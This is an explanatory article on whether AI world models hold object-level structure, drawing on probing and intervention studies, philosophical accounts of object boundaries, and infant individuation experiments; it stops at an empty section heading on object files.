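# Object-like structure in the learned world models of AI systems

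## What object-level structure in a world model means

A world model is the part of an AI system that represents the state of its surroundings and predicts how that state changes. Engineers build world models into robots and game-playing agents to let them plan, and researchers also look for them inside networks that weren't designed to contain them, such as language models. People mostly describe their surroundings as a collection of things, such as cups, chairs and dogs. Whether the internal models of AI systems divide the world in a similar way is an open question. It is hard to answer because "the model represents objects" can mean several things that call for different evidence.

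A system watches through a camera as someone lifts a blue mug off a table, next to a white bowl. It turns each image into a latent state, the list of internal numbers that represents a network's estimate of the situation. It could store the scene as a single list of, say, 256 numbers, each of which depends a little on everything in view, including the table, the hand and the light from the window. Lifting the mug may then change all 256. Alternatively, it could keep a separate record of each object's colour, shape and position. Lifting the mug then changes the positions recorded for the mug and the hand but leaves the bowl's record unchanged.

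The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast between a single state vector and a set of vectors, one for each entity. According to the survey, the per-entity format generalises better to new arrangements of objects. But the work of modelling pairwise interactions grows with the square of the number of objects, and the format assumes that the surroundings divide cleanly into entities.

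A latent state has object-level structure if separate things have separable, reusable representations in it. Separate records have this by design, and some architectures build it in with slots, which are fixed vectors reserved for one object each. But a single block of numbers can have it too. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) describes one format that does this, the tensor product representation. If the vectors m and b describe the mug and the bowl, and the vectors p and q are their tags, each description is multiplied by its tag to get a matrix, and the two matrices are added to give T = m⊗p + b⊗q. In general, every entry of T mixes mug and bowl. But if the tags are linearly independent, there is a vector p* whose dot product with p is 1 and with q is 0, and multiplying T by p* gives back m exactly. With the tags (1, 0)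 and (0, 1), the matrix is the two records side by side. Finding out whether a network has object-level structure therefore takes a test, because looking at the raw numbers isn't enough.

Much of the interest in such tests comes from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, name two gains from finding a simple internal model that determines a network's output. Researchers could describe the computation in natural terms, and they could predict what a change to the network's internals would do, which would help them control it. Both gains are larger if the model's units match ours. If a mug has its own record, a person can read or edit it directly, without first working out which pattern in a tangled list of 256 numbers stands for the mug. Matching units would also make goals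 easier to specify, since "keep the mug upright" has to refer to something inside the system. AI alignment researchers use a theory of abstraction to try to answer formally whether learned units will tend to match human ones. Li and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will find a complete model of this kind in ChatGPT. They note that even a small network trained on the board game Othello, which does represent the board, also relies on brittle heuristics.

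### World models, explicit and implicit

The term "world model" has no settled definition. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of robotic manipulation, describes several competing views. NVIDIA uses the term for systems that learn how an environment behaves and generate video of it. Other groups require the predictions to depend on the agent's actions, and some of these prefer to predict latent states rather than images. All of these views include an internal representation that captures how the environment changes and so allows prediction. *Beyond World Models* (2025) also finds no universally accepted definition. It explains that researchers usually look for a world model with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a given property from a frozen network's internal activity.

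Li and colleagues turn that practice into a definition. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose world is a living room. A camera (the function α) turns the room into an image, and the first part of the network (f₁) turns the image into internal activity, from which the rest of the network computes motor commands. Another function, φ, maps the real room to a floor plan with the robot's position marked on it. The network contains the floor plan as a world model if some simple function g, the probe, recovers it from the internal activity, so that φ(room) = g(f₁(α(room))). The probe must be simple because a sufficiently complicated one could compute the floor plan itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network. Researchers usually require g to be linear.

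Li and colleagues add two conditions to exclude the trivial cases that remain. A world model counts as "learned" only if no equally simple function can read it from the input, and as "emergent" only if none can read it from the output. If one could read it from the output, the task would have forced the network to contain it. The input condition is harder to meet than it looks, because counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of relations such as country and capital. Finding these relations in a language model is therefore not enough to show that the network learned them. Similarly, a probe that finds the mug's position in a vision network is uninformative if the same kind of probe finds it in the pixels.

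The definition covers only the representation of a current state. Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to future work, so a network could meet their criteria without predicting what happens when a hand grasps a mug. They also argue that good prediction does not imply a model. A lookup table of move sequences would predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly, but they see no use in saying that the table has a model of the game.

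Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, sorts systems by how they hold predictive knowledge. An explicit world model has a dynamics function that one can query. An encoder turns the observation into a latent state, and the dynamics function uses that state and an action (in many designs, also a running memory) to predict the next state. Feeding each prediction back in produces a rollout, an imagined sequence of future states. Dreamer and MuZero, which learn to act using such rollouts, are standard examples. An implicit world model has no standalone dynamics function. Its knowledge, including regularities such as the persistence of objects, lies in how its representations are arranged. Oh counts language models and vision-language models in this group.

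With an explicit model, a researcher can start from a latent state that represents the mug on the table, roll it forward under a "lift" action, and inspect where the information about the mug has gone. If the model is implicit, the researcher has to give the network inputs and study its internal activity. Neither design guarantees that the model will represent objects. MuZero learns its latent states only from how well they predict rewards, values and moves, so nothing in its training particularly encourages it to represent a mug that never affects the score.

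### Four claims about objects

When someone reports that a world model represents the mug as an object, they may be making any of these claims:

- A probe can read information about the mug from the latent state.
- The latent state holds that information in separable form, apart from information about the bowl.
- The system uses the information to produce its output.
- The information persists when the mug is out of sight.

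It is easiest to show that information can be read out, but it matters which information. A latent state might record that the scene contains something blue, something white, a mug and a bowl, without recording whether the mug or the bowl is blue. Binding means keeping each object's properties together and separate from those of other objects. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure it. Let F be the list of features in a scene, O the list of objects (each a combination of features), and Z the network's representation. Binding information is I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z), the amount by which knowing the representation reduces uncertainty about which objects are present. To exclude what the features alone explain, the paper subtracts feature information, which gives I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z).

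Suppose a scene is equally likely to hold a blue mug and a white bowl or a white mug and a blue bowl. Both scenes have the same features, so a feature list can't distinguish them. The remaining one bit of uncertainty is about binding, or which color belongs to which object. Huang and colleagues estimate H(O | Z) from a probe's error, which is never below the true value. A weak probe therefore underestimates the binding information, and a failed probe does not prove that the information is absent. They applied the method to vision transformers, which cut an image into small square patches and keep a vector for each patch and a summary vector for the whole image. The summary vector held less than half of the binding information, while the patch vectors together held nearly all of it, so whether a probe can read the information depends on where in the network it is applied.

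A high score on this measure does not establish separability, because Huang and colleagues made their definition neutral about how a network encodes objects. According to Greff and colleagues, separability requires that the features of one object do not interfere with those of another, and that each object's features act as a unit, so that they all disappear together when the object does. The separation must also work for combinations of features absent from training, and all objects need a common format so that the system can compare them. These requirements suggest tests beyond ordinary probing. A colour probe trained on mugs and bowls should work on a teapot without retraining, and overwriting the part of the latent state that stands for the mug should leave every reading about the bowl unchanged. If each new arrangement needs a new probe, the latent state contains information about the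 objects, but their representations may not be separable.

A probe can find information that the system doesn't use. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a latent state made of two parts, where one part contains a perfect world model and the rest of the network reads only the other. A probe on the ignored part will succeed completely, even though nothing in that part affects what the system does. They do not regard this as far-fetched, since a latent state with many dimensions gives a linear probe many chances to find a pattern that matches some aspect of the world. Researchers can test whether information is used through an intervention, in which they deliberately change a network's internal activity to see whether its output changes as predicted. Li and colleagues give the example of a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked the writer's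 sentiment. The network's continuations turned negative when the experimenters held that neuron at zero and positive when they held it at one.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure*, built a protocol around this distinction for physical prediction. They trained three kinds of small network on 900 simulated sequences, divided equally among free motion, collisions and occlusions, to predict eight frames from the previous eight. They then found directions in the hidden state that matched contact between objects or the continued existence of a hidden object, suppressed them, and measured how much the predictions got worse. Because damage to almost any part of a network can harm its output, they also suppressed random directions and directions for the wrong property as controls. The clearest result came from suppressing contact-related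 directions during collisions. Suppressing directions related to hidden objects also affected predictions during long occlusions, but the comparison with controls was mixed. The study is good evidence about how to test whether a network uses object-related structure. It provides no evidence that a network can find objects unaided, because the inputs were object positions and velocities rather than images, so the scene was already divided into objects.

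Persistence has to be tested when the object can't be seen. *Probing Spatial State Representations in Visual Foundation Models* (2026) asks whether an object's bearing can be recovered after it has left the view. It also notes that a popular alternative, checking whether a model distinguishes possible events from impossible ones, does not measure persistence directly.

*Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows that a hidden object can be readable from a model's encoder without persisting in its predictor's output. The experiment tested V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, whose encoder turns video into latent features and whose predictor fills in the features of regions withheld from the encoder. In rendered scenes, a box closed over a ball. A linear probe on the encoder identified what was in the closed box with scores between 0.91 and 1.00 for the next 3.5 seconds. When the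 same probe was applied to the predictor's output for that region, it detected the ball in 2% of scenes about half a second after the box closed, and in none after that. Probing only the encoder would have suggested that the model keeps track of hidden objects.

### This mug and mugs in general

All four claims are also ambiguous between representing a category and representing a particular object. A probe for whether a mug is present tests for the category. To track a particular mug, a system must be able to distinguish it from a second mug of the same make, and a scene with only one mug cannot show whether it can. The ball experiment has the same limit. If the probe had found a ball in the predictor's output, that would have shown that the model predicts a ball there, but not that it predicts the same ball.

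Some formats cannot represent objects as individuals. Greff and colleagues point out that a network which assigns its records by category cannot represent two objects of the same category at once. Assigning records by location avoids this problem, but an object that moves may end up in a different record. They also argue that an object's identity over time cannot depend on its visible properties alone, citing the fairytale prince who is still the prince after he turns into a frog.

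Location also causes a problem for the binding measure. Huang and colleagues stipulate that no two objects share exactly the same features, and observe that in practice location often separates objects that are otherwise alike. This works well for a single image, but if "on the table" is one of a mug's defining features, the mug counts as a different object once it is lifted. The measure captures which properties go together at one moment, but not what makes the lifted mug the same one that stood on the table.

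Individuation means deciding what counts as one thing and what counts as the same thing later. In these experiments, the researchers do this in advance when they label the data. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the line between features and objects depends on the level of description, so "human" can be either. A probe trained on labels for mugs and hands will make predictions about mugs and hands, but it would not reveal a latent state that represents the two as a single unit from the moment the hand grasps the mug.

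## Philosophical arguments about what makes something one object

Whether a world model should represent a hand and the mug it holds as one object or two depends on what makes something one object. Some philosophers address this by asking which boundaries exist in the world whether or not anyone notices them, while others ask what people pick out when they see, touch or hear an object. Both groups write about people and other animals, but a researcher could apply their criteria to a world model's latent state.

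### Boundaries that exist and boundaries people draw

*Fiat and Bona Fide Boundaries* (Smith and Varzi, 1997) divides boundaries into two sorts. A bona fide boundary, such as the surface of a tennis ball, follows a physical difference, which may be a gap such as a crack, or a change in a quality such as material, texture or electric charge. A fiat boundary, such as the equator or the border of Wyoming, follows no such difference and exists because someone draws it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes bona fide boundaries as in some sense objective, and *Drawing Boundaries* (Smith, 2019) explains "fiat" as meaning roughly "human-demarcation-induced".

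The distinction suggests the discontinuity view, on which an object is whatever a closed surface of discontinuities surrounds. A discontinuity is a place where a property such as colour, temperature or motion under a push changes abruptly. A mug is an object on this view because the ceramic ends at its surface, but the handle of a mug made from one piece of clay is not, because nothing changes where the handle meets the body. Smith and Varzi class bumps and protrusions as fiat objects for the same kind of reason. But they don't regard fiat objects as pure inventions. The North Sea has real shores and a fiat edge only where it meets the Atlantic, and people usually have good reasons for where they put borders.

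Smith and Varzi also use connectedness to rule out scattered collections and undetached parts. An entity is connected if, however one divides it in two, the two parts are in contact. Given a part x and a condition φ, such as "is ceramic", the sum of all the connected ceramic wholes that contain x is the largest connected ceramic whole around x. If x is the handle of a mug, the sum is the entire mug. Smith and Varzi require a thing to be three-dimensional, material and maximally connected, so neither the handle nor the mug together with a spoon across the room is a thing. A mug standing on a table is still a separate thing from the table, because in ordinary topology two entities that both include their own surfaces cannot be in contact unless they overlap.

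The result depends on φ, and the definition doesn't say which φ to use. With "is blue" in place of "is ceramic", the same procedure gives a blue region of the mug and leaves out a white stripe. Smith and Varzi also concede that matter is not continuous at the scale of atoms, and that from this perspective even the surfaces of solid bodies belong to the fiat world. They compare such a surface to a smooth curve drawn through scattered data points. They argue that people still need boundaries to describe the objects of ordinary experience. That seems right, but it means that nobody can find the mug's edge by physics alone, without first choosing a scale and a property to measure.

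### From surfaces to actions

The psychologist James Gibson chose the scale by what an animal can do. In *The Meaningful Environment*, he defines a detached object as one whose surfaces are completely surrounded by air or water, so that an animal can move it without breaking the continuity of any surface. A mug is detached by this definition. An attached object, such as a branch on a tree, shares its substance with something else and cannot be moved this way, although a monkey can still grasp it. The classification depends partly on the point of view. Gibson treats a tree as attached for the animals around it, because it is rooted in the ground, but as a detached whole when it is considered as a plant with its roots between soil particles.

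Gibson (1971) also separated objects from substances, in the unpublished manuscript *On the Distinction between Objects and Substances*. He observed that both have a characteristic colour and texture, but only an object keeps its shape. A ball stays round, whereas milk takes any shape, and one can count balls but not milk. Gibson admitted that the line is blurred, because rocks on a beach grade into pebbles and then into sand. He still thought the distinction valid, since a child can see that a rock can be dropped and sand can be poured before learning the nouns.

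Gibson's test uses only one mode of interaction, moving the thing, but one can generalise it to all the ways a system senses or acts on the world. For each mode m, let Dₘ be the set of places where the property the system detects through m changes abruptly. An object is then a region whose boundary lies in Dₘ for several modes. This is stricter than the original discontinuity view, which accepts an abrupt change in any one property.

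The argument for this version is that colour, temperature, movement and sound need not all change in the same place, so when they do, the likely reason is that a single cohesive body ends there. A change in only one of them, such as an edge in colour, has many other possible causes, including paint and lighting.

Suppose someone has just poured hot tea into a blue mug with a painted white stripe. The mug stands on a wooden table at room temperature, and a lamp casts the mug's shadow on the wood. The table below shows what happens at the edges of five candidates for being one object.

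| Candidate | Colour | Temperature | Motion under a push | Sound when tapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | Changes all round | Drops sharply at the surface, less so at the base | Mug slides, table stays | Mug rings, table thuds |
| Handle | Same on both sides of the join | Falls gradually along the handle | Moves with the mug | Whole mug rings |
| Painted stripe | Changes at both edges | No change | Moves with the mug | Whole mug rings |
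| Shadow | Changes at its edge | Almost no change | Nothing to push | Only the table sounds |
| Table | Changes all round | Same as the air | Slides on the floor and carries the mug | Table thuds, mug rings |

The mug has an edge in every column. The stripe and the shadow have one only in colour, and the handle has none where it joins the mug. These results match common sense, but two of the entries raise problems. A push on the table also moves the mug, so by that test alone the table and mug are one object. Only a push on the mug separates them, so the result depends on which pushes a system tries. Temperature is also a problem because after an hour the tea is cold and the mug has no thermal edge, yet it is as much an object as before. The view therefore has to include discontinuities that would appear if someone heated or pushed the thing, as well as those present now. It also needs a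 rule for how many modes must coincide, and there is no obvious number.

### Four accounts of perceptual objects

Philosophers of perception face a related problem. People see mugs but hear sounds, which have no back, edges or colour. If people can still perceive one thing with two senses, philosophers have to explain what that thing is.

Casey O'Callaghan holds that a perceptual object is a structured whole with parts. *Accounting for Action* (Mroczko-Wąsowicz, Ivy and colleagues, 2024) explains that such an object has features such as colour or pitch and usually has parts, which are related in ways that depend on the sense involved, mainly spatial for vision and temporal for hearing. Someone can perceive the whole without perceiving every part, just as one sees a mug without seeing its far side. This lets O'Callaghan explain how sight and hearing share an object. When someone sees and hears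 hands clap, the shared object is the clapping, an event that involves the hands and includes the sound. The account is deliberately broad and counts shadows, melodies and flocks as perceptual objects, along with mugs.

Cohen, in *Multimodal binding as mereological co-constituency*, accepts that people perceive such wholes but denies that this explains binding. Many theorists hold that two features are bound when a perceiver attributes both to the same individual, as with the colour and shape of a green triangle. In the clapping example, the hands have a size and a colour, and the sound has a loudness, but the clapping itself has neither a skin colour nor a size in that sense, so no single individual has all these features. Cohen rejects the reply that a whole inherits features from its parts, because a figure made of a circle and a square would then be both circular and square.

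Cohen's own view is that the visible and audible features are bound because the perceiver represents the things that have them as parts of one whole. In a car crash, the colours belong to the cars and the loudness to the sound, but the perceiver represents the cars and the sound as constituents of a single crash. The view is therefore called co-constituency, and it is "mereological", meaning concerned with parts and wholes. It is a theory of binding across the senses, and Cohen leaves psychologists to find out which parts people group into wholes.

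An experiment that Cohen discusses shows how hard it is to choose between these theories. Van der Burg and colleagues showed people a ring of 24 discs and switched a random subset between black and white every 150 milliseconds. A tone accompanied one of the switches, and participants had to remember which discs had changed with it. They remembered 0.75 discs on average, and the limit never exceeded one. E. J. Green took this as support for the view that a sound and a sight bind by belonging to the same individual, since a sound can be an aspect of only one of several distinct flashes. Cohen replies that a limit on how people group parts into wholes would produce the same result, and that the argument rests on one study of one kind of binding.

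As Mroczko-Wąsowicz and colleagues summarise Green's account, a perceptual object is a set of features that noticeably vary together, in a pattern that some cause keeps stable. For instance, notes in harmonic relation form a chord. Features are grouped this way because handling a stable pattern as a unit takes less processing than handling each element separately. Groups can also nest, so a bird and its flock are both objects.

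Green applied a similarly permissive approach to object files, which in psychology are temporary records that each follow one thing while its known properties are updated. The notice for Green's talk *Objects, Object Files, and Object Principles* (UCI School of Social Sciences, 2016) contrasts two views of what these files follow. Tyler Burge and Susan Carey hold that they follow things that are three-dimensional, cohesive and bounded. Green considers the alternative that they follow whatever the Gestalt criteria of perceptual organisation pick out, and argues that these criteria are far less demanding.

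Matthen, in *Material Objects as the Singular Subjects of External Perception*, gives a stricter account, in which a material object must pass two tests. It must bear features perceived by several senses, so that the thing one sees is also the thing one hears or smells. It must also be a "privileged subject" of motion and action, meaning that its parts appear to move because the whole does. Shadows and sounds fail the first test because each is available to only one sense. Water fails the second, since a stream seems to move only because its parts do.

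Matthen disagrees with O'Callaghan about what a person perceives when a noisy car passes. O'Callaghan thinks the person perceives an event with a visible car and an audible sound as components, while Matthen thinks the person simply sees and hears the car. In one of Matthen's examples, a concertgoer can tell by ear only that a flute is somewhere to the left. When she spots a player whose movements fit the melody, the sound seems to come from exactly there. Matthen attributes this to what he calls generalised completion, in which the perceptual system infers a single body behind the signals and fills in properties that don't directly affect the senses, such as the player's solidity and the back of the player's head. The example describes the experience well, but Cohen could accept all of it and still say that the player and the melody are parts of one performance.

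None of these philosophers discusses the striped mug, so the next table applies their stated conditions to it. The entries for the stripe are the least certain.

| Account | Mug | Handle | Painted stripe | Shadow | Table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and Varzi | Thing | Fiat part | Real edge, but not a thing | Not a thing | Thing |
| Gibson | Detached object | Attached object | Feature of a surface | Not an object | Detached object |
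| O'Callaghan | Object | Object, and part of the mug | Object if seen as a unit | Object, for vision only | Object |
| Cohen | Bearer of visual features | Constituent of the mug | Depends on how people group it | Depends on how people group it | Bearer of visual features |
| Green | Object | Object within an object | Probably an object | Unclear, since mug and lamp sustain its shape | Object |
| Matthen | Material object | Not one, since it moves because the mug does | Not one, for the same reason | Visible only, so not a material object | Material object |

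The mug and the table qualify on every account, or at least bear features in their own right. The accounts differ only in the middle three columns, because they are meant to explain different things. O'Callaghan and Green want to explain how people attend to and track many sorts of item, and O'Callaghan explicitly includes shadows. Matthen wants to explain how animals deal with food, mates and predators.

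### Hard cases

A steel pipe painted half red and half white changes in quality where the colours meet, so on Smith and Varzi's definition there is a bona fide boundary inside the pipe. Under a version of the discontinuity view that relied on colour alone, the pipe would be two objects. The other modes indicate one object, because the pipe moves as a unit when pushed, rings as a whole when tapped and has no temperature step at the paint line. Requiring several modes handles this case well, but only for a system that has those modes. A network that learns from still photographs of pipes bolted to walls can't push or tap them, and the paint may be the sharpest discontinuity available to it.

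Philosophers' criteria disagree about whether a flock of starlings, which has no surface, is one object. Smith and Varzi allow scattered wholes such as the constellation Orion, but only as fiat objects, since they assume that bona fide objects are connected. For Green, the flock is an object as long as the birds' movements remain regular, and it stops including a bird that flies off. By Matthen's second test it is not an object, since the flock moves only because the birds do. To an observer, the birds' common motion looks like that of the parts of a mug, but pushing one bird would not carry the rest along with it. A system that only watches could therefore group the flock and the mug by the same rule, and it could not tell them apart from common motion alone.

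Gibson notes that a cloud may block the view without blocking the way through, so its edge can be seen but not felt. Smith and Varzi count clouds among the fiat objects, with a boundary-like zone instead of a crisp line. They hold that the vagueness lies in the concept and not in the water droplets, since many slightly different collections of droplets equally qualify as the cloud. In *The Formal Ontology of Boundaries*, they list the contrast between crisp and indeterminate boundaries as a further division. Matthen's remarks on liquids suggest treating resemblance to a material object as a matter of degree. Thick paint forms blobs and ripples that last, so it looks more like a material object than water does. By that measure, a cloud would rank low and a lump of wet clay fairly high.

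Gluing objects together raises the question of when two things become one. Smith and Varzi describe two oil drops that drift together until their surfaces merge. There are two drops until they touch, and one afterwards. Smith and Varzi concede that common sense has no satisfying account of the instant of change, while a physicist can describe which molecules are where.

A mug with a glued handle is a harder case than the oil drops, because a thin layer of a different material remains inside it. That layer is a bona fide boundary by Smith and Varzi's definition, but a gentle push moves mug and handle together, while a hard pull separates them at the glue. Whether they count as one object or two depends on how much force the test applies. A similar question arises for the hand that holds the mug. Gibson writes that a tool in use is a sort of extension of the hand and no longer part of the user's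 environment, and that it becomes a separate object again when the user puts it down. By that standard, a world model that represented hand and mug as one object during a grasp would not obviously be wrong, even if the researcher's labels treated them as two.

### The objection from action

Mroczko-Wąsowicz and colleagues object that O'Callaghan, Cohen and Green all leave out action. They argue that moving and acting help to create perceptual objects and may even be part of those objects' structure. Their evidence includes experiments by Paul Bach-y-Rita in which people blind from birth wore a device that turned camera images into patterns of touch on the skin. After training, they began to experience objects at a distance, but only if they controlled the camera themselves. In another study, sounds sped up or strengthened people's responses to touch when the sounds were within 65 to 100 centimetres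 of the body for people standing still, and within about 1.66 metres for people walking.

Other experiments concern event files, which are like object files but also store the action a person took in response. People who have just responded to a yellow square may do worse when a purple square follows, as if the earlier combination of features and response interfered with the new one. Mroczko-Wąsowicz and colleagues conclude that an account that leaves out action is incomplete.

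The best reply distinguishes what helps build a representation from what it represents. A person may have to turn a mug over to learn its shape, but the turning is not part of the mug. The evidence shows that action affects how people bind features, and in the camera experiments it may be necessary, but it doesn't show that actions are part of the objects people perceive. Mroczko-Wąsowicz and colleagues accept that an object can reveal its other sides by moving on its own, and they say that the three accounts' conditions are consistent with a role for the motor system.

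The objection also has less force against accounts that already use action as a criterion. Gibson defines a detached object by whether one can move it, and Matthen's second test concerns what pushes, pulls and gets pushed as a unit. *Objects, Seeing, and Object-Seeing* gives the example of a driver who brakes when a car pulls out in front but drives on when a cloud's shadow crosses the road. Both have visible edges, but only the car can act on the driver physically. On the view that discontinuities must coincide across modes, action is one more mode, probably the most informative one, and the objection is a reason to include it.

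### Objects without representation

Relationist philosophers pose a more basic challenge. They hold that when someone sees a mug, the mug itself is a constituent of the experience. The person stands in a relation to the mug and doesn't need an internal representation of it. If they are right, someone could experience the mug as one thing without representing it as one thing, and researchers who search internal states for object-level structure might be looking in the wrong place.

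Matthen gives a simpler example. A plant puts out more side roots where the soil is moister, which is the right response to conditions at a distance. But the mechanism responds only to water or dryness at the root's own surface. The surface water carries information about the soil beyond, but the plant never extracts it. An organism can therefore respond appropriately to its surroundings without representing them, which makes appropriate behaviour weak evidence of representation. The case doesn't directly support relationism, because roots presumably have no experiences.

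Matthen, following Burge, replies that perception has a constancy that roots lack. Someone listening to a street singer keeps hearing one singer in one place, even though the signal at the ear changes as the singer changes notes, other noises intrude and the listener walks about. The listener must therefore be extracting information about the distant source, and Matthen takes this as the mark of representing it.

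A second reply appeals to perceptual errors. In the McGurk effect, which Cohen uses as a standard example, people watch a speaker say "ga" while a recording plays "ba", and they hear "da". Nobody said "da", so the experience can't consist only of contact with a syllable that someone uttered. The effect persists after people learn how it works, which suggests that it isn't a mistaken judgement either. Relationists don't accept that an inaccurate experience must be a misrepresentation, and they may explain the effect differently, so neither reply is decisive about conscious experience.

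The dispute matters less for world models than it first appears. Suppose a lid hides the mug from the camera, and a system correctly predicts what the camera will show when the lid comes off. If the system isn't just guessing from what mugs usually do, it must have retained some information about this mug. That argument holds whatever the truth about experience. It shows that the information persists, but not that it is separable.

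### What argument alone can establish about a learned model

Arguments of this kind can't show that any trained network has object-level structure. Cohen says that even for people, we should use evidence rather than philosophical argument to determine which theory of binding applies to which case, and that different cases may need different theories. This caution applies even more to networks, whose training and sensory inputs may have little in common with ours.

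The strongest philosophical reason to expect objects in a learned model is probably Matthen's argument from function. Animals that move about have to find food and mates and avoid predators, all of which are bodies that act as units. An animal that knew only the colour and texture at every point in space would not know that there was something it could pick up or that might bite. Similar reasoning applies to a household robot, but it is little help in predicting what a system that predicts video without ever acting will learn. Even for the robot, the argument shows only that representing whole bodies would be useful, not that training will produce such representations or that no other kind of latent state would serve as well.

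Philosophical arguments can rule out some inferences, because a single counterexample is enough to show that an inference is invalid. The plant root example shows that appropriate behaviour does not guarantee representation, and the two-coloured pipe example shows that finding a visual edge does not guarantee finding an object.

It can also improve the design of tests. All six accounts in the second table count the mug and the table as objects, or at least as bearers of features, so a probe tested only on such obvious cases cannot show which criterion the network's units follow. Handles, stripes, shadows and flocks are more informative because the accounts disagree about them. If a network groups a stripe with the rest of its mug but keeps a shadow apart from the table, its units may track what moves together. If it separates the stripe from the mug and the shadow from the table, colour edges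 would explain its behaviour just as well.

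## Experiments on how infants and adults pick out objects

Psychologists have long used this strategy on people, often infants, with displays in which different cues point to different objects. In *Principles of Object Perception*, the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke (1990) points out that infants have no models of most categories of object, so recognition can't hide how they divide up a scene. By contrast, an adult who sees a handle poking out from behind a box already knows that handles belong to mugs.

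### A rod behind a block

Infants can't report what they see, but they look less and less at a display they have seen many times, and they look longer again when something new appears. Kellman and Spelke (1983), in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, used this pattern to test whether infants perceive a partly hidden object as one thing. They showed 32 four-month-olds a black rod whose middle was behind a block. For 16 of the infants, the two visible ends slid from side to side together. For the other 16, the baseline group, only the top end moved. Each infant saw the same display repeatedly until looking time had fallen by half.

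The experimenters then removed the block and showed each infant two moving displays in alternation, a complete rod and a rod with a gap where the block had been. An infant who had perceived one rod behind the block should find the broken rod new. Compared with the last repetition of the old display, infants who had seen the ends move together looked 32.2 seconds longer at the broken rod but only 0.6 seconds longer at the complete rod. In the baseline group the increases were 7.9 and 8.2 seconds, so infants don't simply prefer broken rods. For half of the infants, the rod behind the block was actually two separate pieces, but they could not see this. The effect came mainly from the first showing of each test display and was absent from the second.

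When Kellman and Spelke repeated the experiment with a rod that stayed still, the preference disappeared. Infants looked 4.6 seconds longer at the broken rod and 3.5 seconds longer at the complete one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Other infants, who had seen the rods in front of the block, did tell the two apart. The visible ends of the still rod were aligned and matched in colour and texture, which is enough for an adult to see one rod, but the infants seemed to have no definite impression of what was behind the block.

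*Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI* (Rutar, Markelius and colleagues, 2025) describes a related finding that three-month-olds treated two touching objects as separate if the objects moved relative to each other, but as one if they stood still, even when their colours and textures differed. An infant that age would probably not separate a motionless mug from its table. The review also cites some evidence that infants of three to four months use proximity and connectedness, so motion may not be their only cue.

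Kellman and Spelke took the rod experiment as evidence against Jean Piaget's theory that children come to perceive objects by gradually coordinating their own actions. The rod's motion was the important cue, but the infants only watched it. According to Piaget, infants that age don't yet reach for partly hidden things.

### Spelke's principles

Spelke summarised such findings as principles about how bodies move. The 1990 list consists of cohesion, boundedness, rigidity and no action at a distance. Spelke (1994) reorganised it into three principles:

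- Cohesion: a moving object keeps its connectedness and its boundaries. It doesn't break apart, and it doesn't merge with another object, which is the requirement of boundedness.
- Continuity: a moving object traces exactly one connected path through space and time. It doesn't jump from place to place or pass through other objects.
- Contact: objects move together if and only if they touch.

The contact principle explains the rod result. The rod's two visible ends move together, so by this principle they must be in contact, which is only possible behind the block. When the rod is still, the principle does not apply. The principles are less helpful with a hand that holds a mug. The hand and mug touch and move together, as the contact principle predicts for two objects, but a single cohesive object would move the same way. An observer who had only ever seen them together could not tell from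 their motion that they were two objects.

Infants seem to apply continuity in a limited form. Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues (1995) showed four-month-olds objects that passed behind screens. The infants used the continuity of the path to judge whether they had seen one object or two, but the study found no evidence that they considered whether the time an object spent hidden matched its speed.

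### Counting by path or by kind

Continuity is one cue to whether something is the same object as before. Another is its kind, since a mug that goes behind a screen doesn't come out as a bowl. *Infants' Metaphysics* (Xu and Carey, 1996) tested which of these cues infants use. It starts from the philosophical idea of a sortal, a concept that determines what to count. For example, "How many are there in a pack of cards?" has no answer until someone specifies cards, suits or molecules. Xu and Carey proposed that infants begin with one very general sortal, "bounded physical object", and acquire specific ones such as "dog" or "car" later.

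An experiment with 24 ten-month-olds confirmed that infants can use the paths of objects to count them. It used two screens with a gap between them. For half of the infants, a toy came out from behind the left screen and went back, and then an identical toy did the same on the right. Nothing crossed the gap, so there had to be two toys. When the experimenters removed the screens, these infants looked at a single toy for 9.3 seconds and at two toys for 7.5 seconds, as if they had expected two.

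The next experiment used one wide screen and 48 infants of the same age, with 16 in each condition. A toy duck came out on one side and a foam ball on the other, or a truck and an elephant, but never both at once. Adults conclude that there are two toys. In the final displays, the infants looked at one toy for 7.3 seconds and at two toys for 10.3 seconds. A group that saw only the final displays showed nearly the same preference for two, at 8.3 and 11.7 seconds, so the difference between a duck and a ball had no detectable effect on how many toys the infants expected. A third group saw both toys at once for about three seconds beforehand, and their preference shifted towards the single toy, which shows that infants of this age could do the task. By 12 months, infants succeeded without this help.

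In *Infants' ability to use object kind information for object individuation*, Xu found the same order of development when infants had to judge where one object ends and another begins. Ten-month-olds who saw a toy duck on top of a car, or a cup on top of a shoe, didn't use the difference in kind to tell the two objects apart. They succeeded after seeing one object move relative to the other. Twelve-month-olds could tell them apart by kind alone.

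Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998), in *Object Individuation in Infancy*, suggest another reason why infants might fail the duck-and-ball task. The infants have to compare two separate events, the toys coming out and the final display, which may be harder than noticing an inconsistency within a single event. The ten-month-olds might have noticed that the toys differed but been unable to use that difference. This can't be the whole explanation, because infants of that age passed an equally demanding version when they had seen both toys together, as Van de Walle observes in *Bases for object individuation in infancy*. But using features may make it harder to compare events, so the experiment supports the claim that paths are easier to use than features more strongly than the claim that ten-month-olds can't use features at all.

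### Object files and visual indexes

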